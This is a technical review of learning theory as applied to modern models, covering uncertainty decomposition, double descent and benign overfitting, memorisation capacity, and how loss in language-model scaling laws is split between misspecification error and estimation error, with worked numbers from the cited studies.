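In a separate literature, researchers study how sure a learner should be of a particular prediction. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts, whose names conflict with the terms used in learning theory.

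| What is compared | Learning theory | Hüllermeier and Waegeman |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor and actual outcome | Bayes risk | aleatoric uncertainty |
| Best-in-class predictor and Bayes predictor | misspecification error, or approximation error | model uncertainty |
| Fitted predictor and best-in-class predictor | estimation error | approximation uncertainty |

"Approximation error" is the error caused by a class that is too small, while "approximation uncertainty" is the gap between the fitted predictor and the best one in the class. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) defines approximation uncertainty this way, as the distance between a method's prediction and the best approximation available to it.

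An error is a difference in risk, whereas uncertainty concerns what the learner knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner who knows that a coin is fair with one who considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of ½, and if the coin is fair, neither forecast has any excess risk. But the second learner has high epistemic uncertainty, which more tosses would reduce.

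"Epistemic" often refers to only one of the two parts. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter comparing usage in physics and machine learning, reports that machine learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more data would reduce. Physicists usually mean uncertainty about the underlying physics, and they use "the model" to mean a simulation of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that most methods ignore model uncertainty because it is very hard to quantify. They consider this safe for neural networks, whose model classes are so large that the best member should be close to the Bayes predictor. Jeon and Van Roy believe that even large language models are too small to represent the process that generates their data.

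### Variance over repeated answers

Some recent work on language models uses "bias" and "variance" in another sense. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They studied fixed models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, rather than retraining models on new samples, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Here, bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

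This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning in all the tasks they tested, including science questions and programming. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions and a somewhat higher one on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy.

Variance in this sense differs from estimation error. Suppose a model has learned the exact probability of an event, 0.9, and answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time. Its forecast is the Bayes predictor, so it has neither misspecification error nor estimation error, but its answers still vary. Conversely, a model may repeat a false claim in every answer because the claim was in its training sample. Hägele and colleagues would count this as bias, but it is variance in Geman and colleagues' sense because another sample might have led to a different answer.

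Variance and estimation error also differ in how they can be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, the most they tried, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging required no new training data, whereas an empirical risk minimiser would need more data to lower its estimation error within a fixed class.

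## Models with more parameters than training examples

The textbook curve of risk against model size is U-shaped on the assumption that every added parameter raises the estimation error. This holds at first for least squares with Gaussian inputs, whose estimation error, σ²d/(n − d − 1), grows without limit as the number of parameters d approaches the number of examples n. When d exceeds n, the formula no longer applies, and infinitely many coefficient vectors interpolate the training data, fitting every example exactly, noise included. All of them minimise the empirical risk, but some have a far higher population risk than others, so the estimation error depends on which one the training algorithm returns.

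### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can interpolate training data with almost any labels. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. The table gives the results for two networks without explicit regularisation.

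| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | true | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

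The Rademacher complexity of these networks is therefore close to its maximum of 1. A uniform-convergence bound based on it is too loose to be informative, even though the Inception network classifies 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. Explicit regularisation does not account for this accuracy, since adding weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) and randomly cropped copies of the photographs raised it only to 89 per cent. The two networks in the table fit the true labels equally well but differ by 35 points on new photographs, so accuracy depends heavily on the kind of interpolating predictor that training finds.

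### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues measured how risk changes as a model grows past the point of interpolation in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). Their simplest models were networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training only had to fit the output weights by least squares. When many sets of weights fitted the training data perfectly, they chose the set whose squared weights had the smallest sum, called the minimum-norm solution.

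With 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, the test error first followed the usual U shape as random features were added. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent. They also found it in networks with one hidden layer when all the weights were trainable. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs for each, such a network has 40,000 numbers to fit, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

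Their explanation is that a larger class contains smoother interpolating functions. They fitted ten points on a line with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The larger model's curve was visibly smoother, and the suitably scaled norm of the coefficients fell from 695 to 159.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found double descent in modern deep networks and showed that test error can also fall, rise and fall again as training continues. They related both effects to effective model complexity, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to the number of training examples. More data can therefore increase test error by moving a large model towards the peak. The journal version of *Deep double descent* reports cases in which four times as much data increased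 test error.

The pattern appears when training uses neither early stopping nor regularisation, according to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the pattern with networks trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the discovery of double descent back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. The main advance since 2019 has been an exact theory of the effect in linear regression.

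### Minimum-norm regression with missing features

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the risk of a misspecified model on both sides of the peak. The output is a weighted sum of many independent features, each with mean zero and variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². The learner uses only p of these features. Let S be the sum of the squared coefficients of the features it uses, and U the sum for those it leaves out.

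The left-out features raise the risk in two ways. On a new case, the learner cannot predict any of their contribution to the output, and the variance of that contribution, U, is the misspecification error. In the training data, the same contribution is independent of the features in the model, so it acts as noise and raises the noise variance from σ² to σ² + U.

When n and p are both large, the risk in excess of the noise σ² is therefore

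U + (σ² + U) p/(n − p)  for p < n

U + S(1 − n/p) + (σ² + U) n/(p − n)  for p > n

The first line is the misspecification error plus the least-squares formula with the larger noise variance.

On the second line, the term S(1 − n/p) is signal that the learner misses. The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training input vectors, so it lies in their span, which has n of the p dimensions. Features of this kind are distributed the same way in every direction, so on average a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of the true coefficient vector lies outside that span.

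The last term is the effect of noise. It falls as p grows, for a reason that is easiest to see with a single training example. Suppose the example has feature vector x and its output is off by e. The minimum-norm solution fits this error by adding e·x/|x|² to the coefficients, a change with squared length e²/|x|². With one feature, |x|² can be close to zero, so the change can be very large. With p features, |x|² is about p, so the solution spreads the error over many coefficients and changes each only slightly. The same happens with n examples. When p is close to n, some combinations of the features barely vary in the sample, and fitting the noise along them takes very large coefficients. Adding more features removes these near-zero combinations.

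### A curve with its minimum beyond the peak

Hastie and colleagues let the signal outside the model shrink as features are added. The table applies one of their cases to 1,000 examples, with σ² = 1, a total signal S + U of 5, and U = 5/(1 + p/n)². The two middle columns add up to the estimation error. The last column gives the risk with the best ridge penalty.

| Features p | Misspecification error | Missed signal | Effect of noise | Total, minimum norm | Total, best ridge |
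|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.47 | 0 | 1.12 | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| 500 | 2.22 | 0 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 3.46 |
| 900 | 1.39 | 0 | 21.47 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| 1,100 | 1.13 | 0.35 | 21.34 | 22.82 | 3.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 2.22 | 1.56 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| 2,800 | 0.35 | 2.99 | 0.75 | 4.09 | 3.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4.46 | 0.12 | 4.62 | 4.60 |

Below 1,000 features, the lowest minimum-norm risk is 4.59, at about 210 features. The lowest risk overall is 4.09, at about 2,800. The larger model has more than three times the estimation error of the smaller one, 3.74 against 1.12, but its misspecification error is 3.1 lower.

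In the table, the large model does better because its additional features bring in signal that the small model leaves out. The second descent alone would not make it better. If the features in the model carried the whole signal at every size, the risk would be 0.25 with 200 features and never below 3.47 beyond the peak.

The advantage is modest, since always predicting zero has a risk of 5. With 10,000 features the risk rises back to 4.62, because 1,000 examples span only a tenth of the dimensions and the learner misses most of the signal.

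The same formulas show that more data can increase the risk. In a well-specified model with 1,000 features, a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1, increasing the sample from 225 examples to 900 raises the risk from 4.2 to 9.5, and increasing it further to 2,000 lowers the risk to 1.0. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of double descent, in which the number of features stays fixed and the sample grows.

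Beyond the peak, the effect of noise is the variance in the bias-variance decomposition, and it falls as the model grows. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* likewise found that the variance of neural networks can fall with width. It measured bias and variance separately because test error can fall even while variance rises, if bias falls faster. Several of its variance curves also seem to show the peak, although the study was not designed to look for one.

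### What ridge regularisation does to the peak

A ridge penalty removes the peak. At 900 features, it lowers the risk from 22.85 to 3.24, because the fit no longer has to match the noise along directions in which the features barely vary. The formula for the best penalty is the same as in the earlier ridge example, except that the noise variance now includes U. Hastie and colleagues prove, for a well-specified version of the model, that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that performs as well as the best one in large samples.

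Ridge regression also changes which model size is best. Its lowest risk, 3.24, occurs at just under 1,000 features, almost exactly where the minimum-norm risk is infinite. Beyond that size, adding features raises the risk. An analyst who tuned the penalty would therefore find a single minimum in this problem.

That result depends on the features being unrelated to each other. Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the output depends only on those variables. Each new feature then helps average out the measurement noise, so the risk keeps falling beyond the peak. With many more features than examples, the best ridge penalty is close to zero even though the outputs are noisy, because the measurement noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty.

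Real networks learn their own features, which neither model includes. The theory describes a network directly only if its weights barely move during training.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a predictor fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for this in minimum-norm regression, in terms of how much the inputs vary in different directions. There should be k directions with large variance, where k is much smaller than n, and very many others with small variance. The effect of noise is then at most of order

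σ²(k/n + n/R)

where R is the effective rank of the weak directions, the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If all the weak directions have equal variance, R is simply their number.

Suppose there are ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.00001, that the output depends only on the first ten, and that the learner has 1,000 examples. The weak directions have a total variance of 10, so they act like a ridge penalty of 10/1,000 = 0.01 on the strong ones, which shrinks the useful coefficients by only about 1 per cent. The weak directions also let the learner fit the noise. Each fits a tiny part of it, and on a new input these parts mostly cancel. Noise adds about 0.010σ² to the error through the strong directions and 0.001σ² through the weak ones. Least squares on the ten strong directions alone would have an estimation error of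 0.010σ², so fitting all the noise adds only about a tenth to that error.

The signal must lie in the strong directions. In the table above, all directions are equally strong. With 10,000 features, the noise adds only 0.12 to the risk, but the signal that the learner misses adds 4.46.

Interpolation often makes predictions worse. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, distinguish benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, which clearly worsens predictions without ruining them, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them. The nearest-neighbour rule discussed earlier shows tempered overfitting, with an error of 0.18 when the Bayes risk is 0.1. Overfitting at the peak of double descent is catastrophic.

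Lavie and colleagues also fitted polynomials to noisy samples of several functions. Below the interpolation threshold, the error depended heavily on the degree they chose. Any degree well above the threshold worked, because their scaling of the polynomials made the minimum-norm solution rely more on low-degree terms. They consider this robustness a practical reason to use large models when there is only one chance to train.

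### Is the trade-off obsolete?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the classical theory. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the traditional explanations of generalisation fail for large networks, and that no one had found a precise sense in which these networks are simple. Belkin and colleagues thought double descent showed the limits of classical analysis. In its summary, OpenAI rejected both the statisticians' rule that overly large models are worse and the newer rule that bigger models are always better.

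Wilson argues that learning theory already had the tools to explain all this. The finite-class bound divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among M predictors. A learner can instead divide it in proportion to a prior P chosen before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h then satisfies

population risk ≤ training loss + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n))

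The bound no longer includes the size of the class. If the prior favours predictors with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a network h that compresses to C bits.

If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and compresses to 2,000 bits, the bound with δ = 0.05 limits its error on new photographs to at most 12 per cent. Random labels for ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot compress below that, and the bound exceeds 1. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Rademacher complexity could not do. Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

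He also uses effective dimension, which counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. If the training loss has curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and α is a chosen threshold, the effective dimension is

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

A model with 1,000 parameters has an effective dimension of about 11 when α = 1 if ten of its curvatures are 100 and the other 990 are 0.001. Wilson shows that, in both a deep network and a linear model, the effective dimension rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test loss, so by this measure the models become simpler beyond the threshold.

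*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) also argues against counting parameters. In Belkin and colleagues' random forest experiments, for example, the capacity axis counts the leaves of each tree up to the threshold, and the number of trees being averaged beyond it. Adding leaves lets a tree fit more noise, while averaging more trees smooths the predictions. The second descent begins where the axis switches from leaves to trees.

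The classical theory cannot be defended by claiming that training confines a network to a small, simple subset of its class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a learner confined in this way would fit random labels badly, whereas real networks fit them almost perfectly. Wilson's account avoids this problem because a preference for simple solutions does not rule out complex ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on higher-order coefficients, which fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise.

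The source of this preference in deep networks is less certain. Belkin and colleagues suspect that stochastic gradient descent tends to find small-norm solutions, as it does in linear models. Wilson cites experiments in which other methods did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent, including one that drew weights at random until the training loss was low. He suggests that most of the parameter settings that fit the data, by volume, are simple solutions, but says it is an open question why the preference is stronger in larger models.

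Wilson has the stronger argument about the theory. The two-term identity holds on both sides of the peak, but estimation error does not always rise with the parameter count. In practice, an analyst can count parameters before training but can calculate Wilson's measures, effective dimension and compressed size, only afterwards, so neither gives the best model size in advance. Effective dimension also depends on α and on how one parameterises the model, and Wilson acknowledges that flat solutions do not always generalise better.

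### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small language models directly by training them on random data. They used GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters and sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting them must come from memorisation. The number of bits memorised is the information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode the dataset using the trained model.

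The amount of information the models memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits of precision for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that memorise the most.

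Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, after removing duplicates, and measured the information in each dataset by how well a reference model could compress it. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They hypothesize that a model which can no longer store each example separately has to use patterns that the examples share. The position of the peak fits the linear theory, in which the loss also peaks where the model can only just fit the data.

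Large language models are usually far from this point. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's capacity is 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the data. Text compresses well, but not by that much. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent can return when data are scarce. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained several models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Every model's loss had risen by 200 passes, then fell again with more passes.

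## The two errors in language-model scaling laws

Language models usually train on far more text than they could memorise, and their loss falls smoothly as the model or the dataset grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this decline. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted

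L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the fit determines. The three terms look like the Bayes risk, the misspecification error and the estimation error, and an appendix to the paper justifies the formula with a similar split.

### The risk decomposition behind the law

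Write b for the Bayes predictor of the next token, g for the best possible transformer (the standard design for language models) with N parameters, and f for the network that training returns after one pass through D tokens. Then

L(N, D) = R(b) + [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(f) − R(g)]

E stands for the first term, the entropy of text given the preceding tokens, and A/N^α for the misspecification error. B/D^β stands for the last bracket, which combines estimation error with optimisation error because one pass of gradient steps does not reach the empirical risk minimiser.

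The identity is exact, but the power laws are assumptions. For the size term, Hoffmann and colleagues cited a theorem that the error of two-layer networks falls as N^(−1/2). For the data term, they cited the convergence rate of stochastic gradient methods, which in the worst case is no faster than D^(−1/2). The fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, so both terms fall more slowly than these results suggest. They also assumed that the data term does not depend on N, because the convergence rates they cited do not depend on dimension. In most classical bounds, however, estimation error grows with the number of parameters.

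### The compute-optimal split

Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient, so the total computation is C = 6ND. If C is fixed, D equals C/(6N), and the loss depends only on N. Setting its derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, the size term is therefore β/α times the data term. Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving gives

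N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as √C, which is also the square-root rule that Jeon and Van Roy derived for data from an infinitely wide network.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a in two ways that do not need the formula for L. They found the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute across many training curves, which gave a = 0.50. They also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the best size for each, which gave 0.49. The fitted law gave 0.46. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range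 of tasks.

### How much of Chinchilla's loss comes from each error

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. The table applies three versions of the constants to Chinchilla.

| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu |
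|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict losses that differ by less than 3 per cent, and the size term hardly changes. But the refit roughly halves the data term and raises the floor E by 0.12. Under the refit, the shortage of data adds about as much to Chinchilla's loss as the shortage of parameters, rather than twice as much as under the printed constants.

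Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had printed β with two digits missing, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. They had also averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look negligible, so the optimiser stopped too early. Early stopping also explains why the original confidence interval for a was so narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

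The refit also has wide uncertainties, with standard errors of 0.03 for E, 0.02 for each exponent and 1,293 for B. Raising β by one standard error without changing B would shrink Chinchilla's data term by more than 40 per cent, so B must rise too to keep the predictions close to the data. Even the higher β of 0.37 is far below the value of about 1 implied by the rate of roughly 1/D in Jeon and Van Roy's theory.

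The refit also changes the recommendation for Chinchilla's budget, from 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens under the unrounded original constants to 73 billion and 1.3 trillion, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues used. According to the refit, training the 41-billion-parameter model instead would have raised the loss by only 0.003 nats per token. Gopher was much further from the optimum. The refit gives it a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, for a total of 0.182, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla.

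*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various changes and concluded that its guidance on compute-optimal training is robust. The guidance can be robust even if the attribution is unstable, because researchers can estimate the best ratio of tokens to parameters by comparing models of different sizes at the same compute budget, without knowing the floor.

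### Many fits are about equally good

Very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well, so a better optimiser would not settle the attribution. Over a limited range, a curve with a high floor and steeply falling terms looks much like one with a low floor and slowly falling terms.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the effect on four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They ran the standard fitting procedure, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated all of them to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, the highest estimate of the computation needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times the lowest.

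Part of this spread came from poor optimisation. To measure this, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the space of possible constants into boxes, calculated a lower bound on the fitting error in each, and discarded every box that could not contain the best fit. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But good optimisation did not remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

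### The earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had combined the two variables differently:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q

Here N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants, and p and q are the exponents for size and data. When only one variable limited the loss, p was about 0.076 and q about 0.095. The formula has no floor, so the loss would tend to zero with unlimited parameters and data, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it must level off before reaching zero. The lack of a floor is one reason the exponents are small, because including the constant part of the loss makes the whole loss appear to fall slowly.

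In this law, a shortage of data costs a larger model more. When D is large, the extra loss from finite data is approximately

q(D₀/D)(N/N₀)^((p/q)(1 − q))

which falls as 1/D and grows roughly as N^0.7, much like the classical benchmark d/(2n). Hoffmann's data term is the same for models of every size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

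D also had different meanings in the two papers. Kaplan and colleagues typically trained for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 131 billion tokens in total, but their full dataset had only 23 billion tokens and their smallest had 22 million. Their D therefore counts distinct tokens, which the models usually saw several times, with early stopping to limit overfitting. Hoffmann's D counts the tokens processed during training, mostly in a single pass. Kaplan's version is closer to a measure of estimation error.

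The two groups also gave different advice on model size. Kaplan and colleagues used a separate law for the loss after a given number of training steps, and concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced it to other causes: the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with model size. Correcting these gave excellent agreement with Hoffmann's law, and careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the difference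 to Kaplan's small models and to the omission of embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a larger share of a small network.

### Exponents in later fits

Later studies have mostly found that parameters and data should grow at similar rates. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that learn to fill in masked tokens in any order instead of predicting the next token. The best N grew as C^0.51 and the best D as C^0.49, although these models needed two to five times as much data as next-token models at the same budget. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, replaced most of a transformer's weight matrices with products of two thinner matrices and found exponents of 0.479 for parameters and 0.521 for data.

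In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted Hoffmann's law to two large collections of training runs. Farseer covers 404 combinations of model size and data, and SK-Grid, their own collection, covers 134.

| Fit of the additive law | α | β | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Besiroglu | 0.35 | 0.37 | C^0.51 | C^0.49 |
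| Videau, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Videau, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | C^0.48 | C^0.52 |

The growth rates in the last two columns depend only on the ratio of α to β. A rate near ½ therefore means that the two terms fall about equally fast, whether quickly or slowly.

### What the data term contains

Researchers describe the data term in different ways. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) calls it the estimation error from finite data. Ni and colleagues describe it as the gap between a model after limited training and the same model after full convergence, which is closer to optimisation error.

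Hoffmann's own experiments show that optimisation error is part of it. The final loss was noticeably higher when the learning-rate schedule was designed for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the actual one. Models trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, also reached a lower loss than those trained with Adam. Neither choice changes the Bayes predictor, the hypothesis class or the empirical risk minimiser, so the differences in loss are entirely optimisation error.

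Single-pass runs cannot show how large this part is. If every step uses new text and the batch size is fixed, doubling the data also doubles the number of steps, and the loss falls for both reasons at once. Separating the two effects requires changing the number of steps while keeping the number of distinct tokens fixed, for example by repeating data.

The size term may not be pure misspecification error either. It estimates the excess loss that a network of size N would still have after training on unlimited data. Even with unlimited data, gradient descent might not find the best network of that size, and A/N^α would then include the resulting extra loss.

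### Do the two terms simply add up?

In an additive law, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues tested this by fitting smooth surfaces to the measured losses and estimating how the benefit of data changes with model size. On the Farseer runs, larger models mostly benefited more from extra data. One would expect this if estimation error grows with capacity, because a larger model then has more of it for the data to remove.

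They proposed a law with one more constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's law. The excess loss is U = (A/N^α)^k with unlimited data and V = (B/D^β)^k with an unlimited model. When both data and model size are limited, it is (U^(1/k) + V^(1/k))^k. If U and V are both 0.1, the combined excess is 0.2 when k = 1 and 0.13 when k = 0.4. As k approaches zero, it approaches the larger of U and V, so a law that takes the maximum of a size term and a data term is the opposite extreme from an additive one. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main collections, but between 0.77 and 0.90 on a set of code models and on Hoffmann's original measurements, where the new law was no more accurate than the old one.

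Within the range of the SK-Grid runs, the additive law's predictions are off by 0.8 per cent on average and the coupled law's by 0.3 per cent. Both look like good fits, but they divide the loss very differently. The table applies Videau's constants for SK-Grid to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Law | Floor | Misspecification error | Extra loss from finite data | Predicted loss |
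|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.75 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.64 |
| Coupled | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 2.64 |

The predicted loss is the same to two decimal places, but the misspecification error is two and a half times as large under the coupled law. Videau and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because none of their models was large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore determine the total loss, but not how much of it is a constant floor and how much is a slowly falling term. On Farseer, the coupled law's floor was only 0.03, which they do not interpret as the real entropy of text.

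The best evidence for the coupled law comes from extrapolation. For SK-Grid runs with both larger models and more data than any in the fit, the coupled law's average error was 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the additive law. However, there were only three such runs, and on the seven similar Farseer runs the two laws did about equally well. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the additive law predicted losses far too low for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so they left those runs out of their main fit.

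Comparisons between datasets give another reason to doubt that the law is exactly additive. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some mostly English and one entirely code. For models with the same N and D, the reducible loss on one dataset was approximately a constant times the reducible loss on another raised to a power between 0.88 and 1.13. A sum of two power laws raised to any power other than 1 is no longer a sum of two power laws, so the additive law cannot hold exactly on both datasets. Kaplan's formula with a floor added keeps its form when its reducible part is raised to a power. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this formula, though they consider the correct one an open question. The powers are close enough to 1 that an additive law could still be a good approximation on every dataset.

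### Resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why errors fall as power laws. One is variance-limited scaling, in which a model is already close to a limiting behaviour and the remaining error comes from random fluctuations around it. For a model of fixed size trained on D examples, these fluctuations raise the loss by an amount proportional to 1/D, as in the earlier trace formula for misspecified models. By a similar argument, if the data are fixed and the network is already large, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width.

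In resolution-limited scaling, the model divides the space of inputs into small regions and makes roughly independent predictions in each. If the data lie on a surface of dimension d and the model fits a linear function in each of N regions, the earlier rate for cells, K^(−2s/d), applies with smoothness s = 2, which gives

misspecification error ∝ N^(−4/d)

Bahri and colleagues credit the argument about piecewise linear functions to Sharma and Kaplan. The same reasoning applies to data when the model is very large, because the distance from a new input to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d).

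| What limits the loss | What increases | Predicted decline | Which error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | parameters | slow, about N^(−4/d) | misspecification error |
| Model size | data | 1/D | estimation error |
| Data | data | slow, about D^(−4/d) | estimation error |
| Data | width | 1/width | fluctuations caused by finite width |

Bahri and colleagues tested the slow rates by training networks to imitate randomly generated networks whose input dimension they had chosen. The data exponents followed 4/d. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the dimension. The exponents changed when they added noise to the images or used different images, but not when they merged the image categories into broader ones, as one would expect if the exponents depend mainly on the geometry of the inputs. They also found the variance-limited exponents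 of 1 across different architectures and datasets.

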